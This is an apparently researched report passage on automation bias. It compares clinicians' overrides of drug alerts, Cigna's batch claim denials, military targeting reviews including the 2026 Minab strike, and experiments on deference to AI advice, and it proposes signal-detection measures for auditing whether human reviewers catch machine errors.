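*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,361 alerts about ibuprofen and similar anti-inflammatory drugs at Sanford Health, an American health system. Some people have variants of the gene CYP2C9 that make them break these drugs down slowly, so the drugs can build up and may increase the risk of side effects such as stomach bleeding. When a clinician ordered one of the drugs for such a patient, an alert interrupted them, with the option to remove the drug already selected.

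Emergency staff overrode 3 of 75 alerts (4%). Rheumatologists, who treat arthritis and related diseases, overrode 64 of 112 (57%). Familiarity with the patient probably explains much of the gap. An emergency doctor often meets the patient for the first time, while a rheumatologist may be renewing a drug the patient has taken for years.

The patients' prescription histories support this explanation. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had been on one of these drugs before, but 3.9% for patients who had not. After adjustment for gene type, primary care and how the clinician placed the order, the odds of an override were still about 39 times as high for patients with an earlier prescription. The alert proposed removal in both groups, so the number of clicks cannot explain the difference.

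Habit might explain some overrides, because renewing a drug takes less thought than replacing it. Massmann and colleagues found that clinicians overrode about 75% of alerts when the last prescription was less than 409 days old and about 29% when it was older. A recent prescription is better evidence that the patient tolerates the drug, but it is also easier to renew without thinking. An earlier prescription also does not establish that the current clinician knew how the patient had fared. The researchers chose the 409-day cutoff because it separated overridden alerts from accepted ones, which probably exaggerates the contrast.

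The researchers did not collect patient outcomes, so it is unclear whether the clinicians were right. A patient who has taken one of these drugs for a year without trouble can still develop a bleed, and long-term use at high doses raises that risk.

### The reasons clinicians record

The reasons that clinicians enter when they override an alert mostly don't reveal what they knew. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers 3.1 million interaction alerts from ten American sites in 2016. Clinicians overrode 91% of the alerts and chose a reason from a menu for 71% of the overrides. The table gives the seven most common types of reason.

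| Type of reason | Share of recorded reasons | Sites offering it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 39.6% | 5 |
| Not clinically significant | 20.5% | 9 |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 18.2% | 9 |
| Patient tolerated the drug before | 5.9% | 5 |
| Dose adjusted | 5.1% | 3 |
| Unrelated to drug interactions | 4.2% | 7 |
| Someone else's responsibility | 2.6% | 4 |

Prior tolerance seems to have mattered a lot at Sanford, yet it makes up only 5.9% of these reasons. Half the sites did not offer it as a choice, so doctors there who relied on it had to choose something else or leave the reason out. One site that required a reason for every override supplied two-thirds of all the reasons, so the shares also depend heavily on the choices that site offered.

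The ten sites offered 177 different override reasons, and 89 of them, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", had nothing to do with drug interactions. Many sites used a single menu for every kind of medication alert, and one menu had 100 entries. Wright and colleagues suspect that clinicians faced with a long list often pick the first item or a random one. In earlier studies, clinicians who had to type a reason often entered a space or random characters to get past the screen.

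Even a sensible choice can be hard to interpret. At nearly every site, a clinician who promised to monitor the patient still had to order the test separately. A clinician could also choose "defer to pharmacist", but the software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist, so the clinician might assume the pharmacist was handling a risk the pharmacist knew nothing about.

### What the analyst can check

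A targeting analyst often sees only a name or a location and whatever supporting material the system displays. The officers who described Lavender said the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked information about the wider airspace.

David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who have studied automation bias in healthcare, argue that the bias grows when a machine's output takes a lot of work to verify. A person has to find the relevant evidence and work out an answer independently, which makes it tempting to accept the machine's answer instead. A doctor who doubts an alert about high potassium can open the patient's latest blood test. An analyst who doubts that a man is a militant might have to read months of intelligence reports, and may not have access to all of them.

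This does not explain why doctors dismiss alerts that are hard to verify. If they deferred to the software whenever checking was difficult, they would accept those alerts. Doctors probably dismiss them because, unlike analysts, they already have a decision to fall back on.

Military reviewers sometimes have information that should make them hesitate. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound.

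The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described a series of smaller errors. They blamed outdated intelligence, overreliance on AI and cuts to the staff who protect civilians, none of whom had reviewed the site. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said the order for such a large assault had left less time to finalise targets.

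The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons’ Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn* relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date, and approved the strikes. Two sources attributed the decision to "expediency".

If the report is right, the commanders acted much like a doctor who overrides a drug alert. The account relies on unnamed sources and concerns one set of decisions, so it cannot show how often commanders dismiss such warnings. It does suggest that the military's problem at Minab was more than a lack of information, because someone had recorded that the intelligence was old and the people with the authority to wait went ahead anyway.

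### Learning what happened

Doctors often find out how their patients fared. A patient returns for another prescription, a blood test comes back normal, or a colleague calls about a bleed. But this feedback is a poor guide to individual alerts, because harm is uncommon even when the risk is real. If 2% of overrides led to harm, a doctor who made 30 of them would have about a 55% chance of seeing no harm, and could then easily conclude that the alerts were worthless.

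An analyst may get misleading feedback. After a strike, the American military carries out a battle damage assessment, and its first two stages cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. If the software proposed the wrong building and the missile destroyed it, the answer to both questions is yes. The strike would look like a success unless someone also asked who had been inside.

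A third stage draws on all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported for CNN that commanders had not ordered this stage for Minab by early July, four months after the strike. His sources said that it almost always comes immediately after a noteworthy strike. Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but US Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see the results. Other commanders were still attacking Iran and could have used the results to avoid similar mistakes.

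A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying that the Pentagon had meant its independent investigation to replace the third stage and that the work took longer because the failures went back years. Under either explanation, the people approving targets in the meantime did not have the findings.

The American military had planned a better system for learning about civilian harm. Its 2022 action plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, due for completion by the end of September 2025. In May 2026, DoD OIG (2026), the office of the Pentagon's inspector general, reported that the department had not fully implemented any of the objectives. Several of the findings concern feedback:

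- The Army was developing a shared database of civilian harm, but it stopped paying for the work. The main text describes the database as on track in February 2025 for use that October, while an appendix reports that user testing had found it unusable.
- Most of the military's major commands had set up cells to assess reports of civilian harm. Only a few had exercised them, and the staff lacked training.
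- The Joint Staff had issued guidance for these cells without minimum standards, such as a list of questions to answer or sources to consult.
- The Army had reopened a school for red teams, groups that challenge a plan from the outside and help to prevent mistaken target identification. It later stopped funding the instructors.

Pentagon officials dispute parts of this. The Under Secretary for policy said the department was complying with the law and did not need the compliance plan the inspector general recommended. The Joint Staff objected to several findings but, according to the inspector general, provided no additional evidence. The inspector general evaluated whether the department had carried out its plan, not whether analysts made worse decisions without it. The fieldwork also ended in September 2025, before the war with Iran.

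The gap still mattered during the war. The Intercept (2026) reports that on the day the inspector general's findings came out, the commander overseeing the war said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept suggests that the defunded database could have helped. It might have eventually, but it had failed its user tests and was still some way from being useful.

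The Pentagon still counts some civilian deaths. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), it acknowledged 153 for 2025, a total that excludes deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. But an analyst can learn little from an annual total unless someone traces each death back to the recommendation and the person who approved it.

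### Consequences for the reviewer

A harmed patient can sue the doctor for malpractice or complain to the licensing board, and the doctor's colleagues may hear of the mistake. Wright and colleagues note that a recorded override reason can serve as evidence in a malpractice dispute, since it documents that the prescriber knew of the danger and had a reason to continue. This may explain some entries better than any wish to inform other staff.

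Clinicians at the ten sites overrode 91% of alerts, even though a dismissed warning looks bad in a lawsuit if the patient is harmed. Fear of being sued is evidently not enough to make them follow the software, though they might override even more alerts without it. The risk of a lawsuit may also be remote in practice, since most overrides harm nobody.

Relatives of someone killed in a strike generally have no comparable way to sue the analyst who approved the target. Discipline has to come from the military, which also ordered the strike. The military does sometimes act. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director after the F/A-18 shootdown, but the victim was an American pilot, and his own service had every reason to demand answers.

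United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike was a war crime. The Pentagon's investigation has moved slowly. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that top officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest, although they had made no final decision. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require it to release the report, at least to lawmakers.

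Recent policy may have weakened accountability further. Allam (2026) interviewed more than a dozen current and former national security personnel for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. They said that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force, broadened the categories of target and fired inspectors general. The effect on individual analysts can only be inferred, but an analyst who expects no investigation has less to fear from a wrongful approval, and might still have to explain the rejection of a genuine target to a commander the same day.

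### The doctors at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a system called PXDX to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The case suggests that doctors don't override machines in the clinic because of their training or professional culture, which should have led Cigna's doctors to override the system too.

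The system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. If a test was not on the list, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employed to review claims. The medical directors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

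These details come from internal records and former employees. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each. The records include denials but not the recommendations that doctors rejected, so there is no override rate to compare with those in hospitals. Still, nobody could weigh the medical case for a blood test in 1.2 seconds, which is far less than the 20 seconds described in the Lavender testimony.

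Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give further details. According to Cigna, the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, disputed the company's stated reason for building PXDX, saying it had paid these claims before it introduced the system.

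Two Cigna members later sued the company in California, alleging that it had failed to conduct the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. According to The Hospitalist, their complaint also cites the 1.2-second average. The figure probably comes from the same reporting, so the lawsuit adds little independent support for it.

The medical directors were qualified doctors, but they worked in conditions closer to those the Israeli officers described. They saw neither the patient nor the patient's file. Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PXDX cases. They were also unlikely to hear about mistakes, since the company expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If a denial was wrong, the patient paid, usually a few hundred dollars.

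Cigna had little reason to review claims more closely. A conventional denial went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as the test itself. The company estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Properly reviewing each claim would have used up most or all of that saving.

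One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test, which a doctor had ordered for Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, because he had persistent bone pain. The test found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the records and found that it had been medically necessary. A longer review did not correct the error while the reviewer worked for the company that would have to pay.

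The case is good evidence that medical training does not by itself make people sceptical of a machine's output. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because the medical directors may not have particularly trusted the program. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team behind PXDX, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. If he is right, the company arranged for approval to be nominal from the start.

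It is also unclear which circumstances mattered most. PXDX recommended denials, and the doctors' easiest response was to approve them. They might have behaved the same way with more time or better feedback, though probably not if they had known the patients.

Soldiers' behaviour has varied with circumstances too. The Patriot commanders who restrained their system after the Tornado shootdown had quickly learned that a Patriot crew had killed two allied airmen, and they had reason to fear killing more. At the start of the war with Iran, commanders reportedly approved targets despite warnings about the intelligence behind them, while under orders to strike quickly.

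## What do experiments with target identification show?

People accepted a machine's advice about targets much more often in some experiments than in others. Army cadets classifying aircraft rarely switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. People deciding whether to fire a missile deferred to a robot in most disagreements, even though its advice was random. Much of the difference probably comes from how easily participants could work out the answer themselves. Researchers running an experiment know the right answer and record every decision, so they can calculate the rates that are missing from accounts of real weapons.

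### The West Point study

Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment in May 2025 at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, offering 0.1% of the course's points as a reward, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

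Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten real rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. The five easier rounds showed enough of the aircraft to identify it. Some of the harder ones hid one of the three features completely.

Participants answered first. A message then gave the opinion of a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. Participants could keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, no advice arrived and the first answer stood. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so even the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong about half the time.

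In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 20 times out of 516 (3.9%), and civilians 143 times out of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages understate how often each group switched to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong, because it was wrong in only about half of those rounds. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

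Even these estimates include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the bad advice agreed with it. Practice scores give a rough idea of how often people abandoned a correct answer. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did equally well in the real rounds, wrong AI advice contradicted a correct answer about 200 times, and they switched to the wrong answer in about 10% of those cases. The same calculation gives about 35% for civilians, but they got only 52% of the practice rounds right, little better than chance, so they had less reason to stick with their answers.

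Cadets also changed their answer more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%) made almost no difference. Civilians responded little to either detail.

Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cadets' trust was better calibrated. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the description did not include how often the advice was right. Operators who respond to such assurances will do well only if the assurances are accurate. The Army had trained Patriot crews to trust their system, so greater sensitivity to official assurances would not have protected the Tornado.

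Overall, cadets changed their answers much less often than civilians, but the paper is inconsistent about the rates. Its summary statistics give 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while the text gives 6.5% and 11.6% for what appears to be the same measure.

### Did participants refuse good advice?

The paper also reports "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of cadets' rounds and 45.1% of civilians', but these figures probably don't measure how often each group refused correct advice from the AI.

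According to the paper's text, the analysis covered only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of rounds suggests that it covered all the easier rounds with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the expected total is about 524 rounds, and the paper reports 516. For civilians, the expected total is 1,560 and the paper reports 1,592.

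If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, they received correct advice about 258 times. The paper counts 229 of these rounds, or 89%, as rejections. If all 229 were real refusals, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of the rounds with correct advice, but the same cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. In most of the 229 rounds, the cadet had probably answered correctly and the AI had agreed, so the cadet had no reason to change the answer.

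The paper's appendix does not separate these rounds from real refusals, so the 44.4% and 45.1% don't measure how often participants refused the AI's advice. The counts also don't support the paper's claim that participants were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The automation bias figures don't have this problem, because a participant who switched to the AI's wrong answer must have started with a different one.

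### Why did the cadets make fewer mistakes?

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI probably helped the cadets, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Cadets scored much higher than civilians on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI (0.41 against 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1). But in the adjusted analysis, higher scores did not predict fewer mistakes. If education explains the cadets' results, it probably worked through something the index did not measure.

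The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft and may have needed less help, but this seems to explain little of the gap. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same task to about 9,000 civilian adults, including the 702 in the comparison group. Each additional correct answer in practice was associated with only about one percentage point less switching. The cadets averaged about 1.3 more correct answers than the comparison group, while the gap in switching was nine points by the summary statistics. Five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so its real effect could be larger.

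Other differences are harder to rule out. The cadets were at an American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries. The two surveys were three years apart, and in that time many people began using AI tools. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person still knew little about AI. Their argument makes the comparison reasonable, but it does not show that cadets would have done better than civilians surveyed in the same year.

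The cadets were not experienced operators either. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers, who might do better or worse.

### What the nine-country survey adds

Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most.

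The paper compares this curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. On this account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some exposure trust it too readily, and people with the most exposure know when to question it.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because switching is only a mistake when the advice is wrong. People in the middle of the curve may have accepted more bad advice, more good advice or both. A more informative result is that, among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that the more knowledgeable participants were better at choosing when to follow the AI, though people with more exposure to AI may also differ in other ways.

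People's view of the adviser also depended on its supposed training. They switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but preferred the AI when the adviser was still being tested. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Harder rounds increased switching by about three percentage points.

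### Random advice about whether to kill

The aircraft task ended with a classification. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, added a decision about whether to fire. Participants in their simulated drone campaign read a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each. Four had a symbol for enemies and four had a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to launch a missile. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

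In the first experiment, 135 people met the robot in person or as a projection on a screen. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. In the second, 423 people took part online and reversed their identification in 67.3% of disagreements. Participants reversed their decision about the missile in 61.9% of disagreements in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

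The reversals made participants less accurate. In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. The robot disagreed at random, so in the first experiment it was right in only about 28% of disagreements, the rate at which participants' initial identifications were wrong.

They had no way of knowing this, although the robot had told them it could make mistakes. Participants in the second experiment rated the robots as better at the task than themselves, and those who thought a robot more intelligent were more likely to defer to it. People have some reason to defer if they barely saw a symbol and believe that a capable machine saw it clearly. The experiments are strong evidence that people will follow a machine whose accuracy they cannot judge, but they don't show that people would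 keep following one they had seen fail.

Participants were selective about when they followed the robot. They were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a correct one, and those who kept their answer had been more confident in it (about 66 out of 100 in the first experiment, against 49 for those who reversed). Participants were also harder to persuade to kill than to hold fire. The odds of reversing the missile decision were about twice as high for people who had first identified an enemy as for those who had first identified civilians. But people who reversed their identification in the first experiment were no more confident afterwards, so many of them changed a life-or-death decision while still unsure who was right.

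Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. Participants reversed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with an expressive humanoid and 65.1% with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box. Targeting software without a face or voice could therefore be almost as persuasive as a humanoid robot.

People may resist a machine more when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, but these are people's own explanations, and few would describe themselves that way. The participants in the drone simulation had to answer a question of fact, which a computer may seem more qualified to judge.

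### Comparing the experiments

The 23% in the nine-country survey is not directly comparable with the 58.3% and 67.3% in the drone simulation, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. Advice that is randomly right half the time will disagree with about half of first answers, however accurate the participant is. If participants switched only after a disagreement, they switched in about 46% of disagreements. This is an upper limit, because some may have switched for other reasons. The table applies the same calculation to the cadets, using the higher of the paper's two overall rates.

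| Experiment | Participants | Evidence available to them | Gave way when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point | 236 cadets | Visible features of an aircraft, some hidden | At most about 28% |
| Nine-country survey | About 9,000 adults | The same | At most about 46% |
| Drone simulation, in person | 135 people | Memory of a brief image | 58.3% |
| Drone simulation, online | 423 people | Memory of a brief image | 67.3% |

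People deferred to the advice most often when they had the least evidence of their own. This fits Lyell and Coiera's argument that automation bias grows when an output is hard to verify. A person can compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, but the symbol in the drone simulation had disappeared by the time the robot spoke. The experiments also differed in their participants, advisers and scenarios, so the table cannot isolate the effect of being able to check.

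### Does it matter who answers first?

In all of these experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. That could make them more resistant to the advice, since they had to examine the evidence and might be reluctant to abandon an answer they had just given. But answering first cannot fully explain the cadets' low error rate, because participants in the drone simulation also answered first and still deferred to the advice most of the time.

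None of these experiments varied whether people saw the advice before or after answering. A proper test would give everyone the same pictures and advice, and randomize that order for each person. It would need to include correct as well as wrong advice, because a person who is merely reluctant to change an answer will resist both.

Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on a task with much lower stakes, planning healthy meals. Interventions that encouraged analytical thinking reduced overtrust in the AI's advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request, might help with more serious decisions, but they did not test either idea.

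In some Canadian defence research, participants had the machine's indication from the start of the task. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes tests of automatic target detection. Participants were told beforehand how reliable the aid was, usually between 50% and 100%, and how likely it was to detect a soldier rather than a civilian. People who knew the aid's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. They also detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whichever way it was biased. Following a machine can be the right choice when it provides useful information, which the random advisers in the other experiments did not.

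The order also affects what researchers can learn. If a participant says "friendly", hears "enemy" and changes the answer, the advice almost certainly caused the change. But an analyst who sees a suggested target first and then approves it may have been persuaded by the suggestion or may have reached the same conclusion independently. Researchers couldn't tell which from a targeting cell's approval records, even if a military published them.

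### What the experiments leave out

Unlike the cadets, the officers who described Lavender saw the software's answer first, so many probably had no opinion of their own to defend.

They also had a much larger workload than the cadets, who each had ten aircraft to classify. No commander was waiting for the cadets' answers or had told them to accept the software's list. The cadets did not have to justify rejecting advice, and their wrong answers harmed nobody.

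Lack of time alone doesn't explain the difference well. Cadets had at most 10 seconds to identify an aircraft, while one Israeli officer described spending 20 seconds on a target. A person can compare a wing with a diagram in a few seconds, but that is hardly enough time to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group.

The advice at West Point was also wrong half the time, whereas Lavender was reportedly wrong 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In an experiment with ten rounds and no feedback on the real answers, participants can't become complacent from months of good results.

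Some of these differences could make real analysts more careful than the participants. Someone who knows that a strike will kill people may look harder than a student completing a 12-minute survey. The cadets' 8.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often officers in a targeting cell would accept wrong advice. The pressure to approve suggests that the figure is too low, but even that is uncertain.

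The West Point experiment also could not measure errors of omission. When no advice arrived, participants had no second chance to answer, so the researchers could not see whether getting no advice reassured them.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that future laboratory experiments use teams to study what happens when standing orders tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Such experiments could also vary the length of the queue and whether a commander is waiting, two of the pressures that the officers in Gaza described but the cadets did not face.

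## How can anyone tell whether review is catching errors?

Outside an experiment, a hospital or targeting cell usually knows which outputs its staff accepted or overrode, but not which were wrong. The override rate alone cannot show whether review is catching errors, because someone who rejects outputs at random can have the same rate as someone who rejects wrong outputs. Override rates are still among the most common measures in medicine, and ten of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported one.

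The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. To apply that standard, an organisation needs to know how many of the machine's errors a reviewer stops and how many good outputs the reviewer rejects.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Two people review the same list, and each rejects 50.

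| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 10 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 60 | 95 |

Unlike Reviewer A, Reviewer B can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. B rejects 5% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, which is about what would happen if B picked 50 recommendations to reject at random.

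The share of correct decisions is also a poor guide, because someone who approved the whole list without reading it would be correct 900 times, compared with 930 for A and 860 for B.

### Recognising errors and being willing to reject

An override rate mixes together how well a person recognises wrong outputs and how readily that person rejects anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study how well people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory starts from two rates:

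- The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. A false alarm here is the reviewer's mistake, not the machine's.

The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. For reviewer A, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(1.1%) is −2.29, so d′ is about 2.0. For B, the two rates are equal, so d′ is 0. d′ measures the sensitivity of a person's judgement, which differs from the sensitivity of an alert system.

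The formula assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks, and that wrong outputs look worse on average. The distance between the two averages is d′. The reviewer rejects anything that looks worse than a certain threshold, which the theory calls the criterion:

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A high criterion means the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before rejecting a recommendation. Reviewer A's criterion is about 1.3. If A lowered it to 0 without getting better at recognising errors, A would reject about 85 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 139 of the 900 right ones. The override rate would rise from 5% to 22%, but d′ would still be 2.0.

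A would then be right less often than someone who approved everything (about 85% of the time against 90%), but would let through 15 wrong recommendations instead of 60. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrongful strike is than a lost target. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, management professor Michael Santoro argues that doctrine and rules of engagement should set this balance in advance, because operators under pressure cannot do so consistently.

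Santoro also argues that an operator who has no more information than the system cannot reliably correct its individual decisions. He offers no data, but an army could test the claim by measuring such operators' d′, which should be close to zero if he is right. A low d′ would not identify the cause, though, because poorly designed interfaces, too little time and gaps in training can also stop people from noticing relevant evidence, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026).

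Recommendations can shift people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before saying yes, without changing their overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence with AI tools that made no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people working alone. The amount of evidence needed did not differ significantly between people who only explored the evidence and people working alone.

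Participants who knew more about the task were better at recognising themes, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion. A hit in this experiment meant correctly identifying a theme, not catching an AI error, and each person judged only 20 sets. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a recommendation can change people's criterion than it is of how well they catch a machine's mistakes.

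### Checking a random sample

To calculate a hit rate, an organisation must find out which outputs were wrong, including those the reviewer accepted. It needs a record of every output and the reviewer's response, and can then ask experts to re-examine a random sample.

For a drug alert, a hit means changing the order when the alert is correct, and a false alarm means changing it when the alert is wrong. Medical studies have mostly not measured either one. The studies covered by *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* judged the alerts that clinicians overrode, not the ones they accepted. Suppose that clinicians at two hospitals each override 80 of 100 alerts, and that experts judge 64 of those overrides appropriate and 16 inappropriate. The hospitals could still differ in how many of their 20 accepted alerts were correct.

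| | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted alerts that were correct | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Hit rate | 20 of 36 (56%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| False-alarm rate | 0 of 64 (0%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

X and Y would both publish an override rate of 80%, with 80% of overrides appropriate, even though clinicians at X recognise correct alerts fairly well and those at Y do no better than chance.

A fuller audit can check a sample of cases. For reviewer A, experts could check all 50 rejections and a random 200 of the 950 approvals. If 13 of those 200 were wrong, the estimate for all the approvals would be 950 × 13 ÷ 200, or about 62 errors. Since A rejected 40 errors, the estimated hit rate would be 40 ÷ (40 + 62), or 39%, close to the true 40%. But sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 28% to 55%. If only 1% of the approvals were wrong, the sample would contain about two errors, too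 few to estimate A's hit rate with much precision.

The experts should judge each case without seeing the machine's output or the reviewer's decision, either of which could sway them. The audit should also include cases in which the machine gave no output, such as drug orders without an alert. Otherwise it will miss errors of omission.

Experts may disagree about what counts as an error, as the research teams did when they judged overridden drug alerts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on the European Union's AI law, asks who should set the standard. If the company that supplies a hiring system defines fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority groups, it is unclear whether the person overseeing the system must accept that definition. An auditor can at least calculate the hit rate under each plausible standard and report how much it varies.

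A blood test can show whether a patient's potassium rose, but investigators may never be able to establish whether a man killed in a strike belonged to an armed group. Auditors could instead check whether the evidence available at the time supported the recommendation. This would be a fair test of the analyst, but if the intelligence was outdated, as it might have been at Minab, auditors who relied on it would repeat the analyst's error.

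### Planting cases with known answers

An organisation can also mix cases with known answers into reviewers' work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how airports do this with a system called threat image projection. The software sometimes inserts a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into a bag's X-ray. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, and the software records whether they caught the inserted one and gives them feedback.

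Many countries require the system. European Union rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats.

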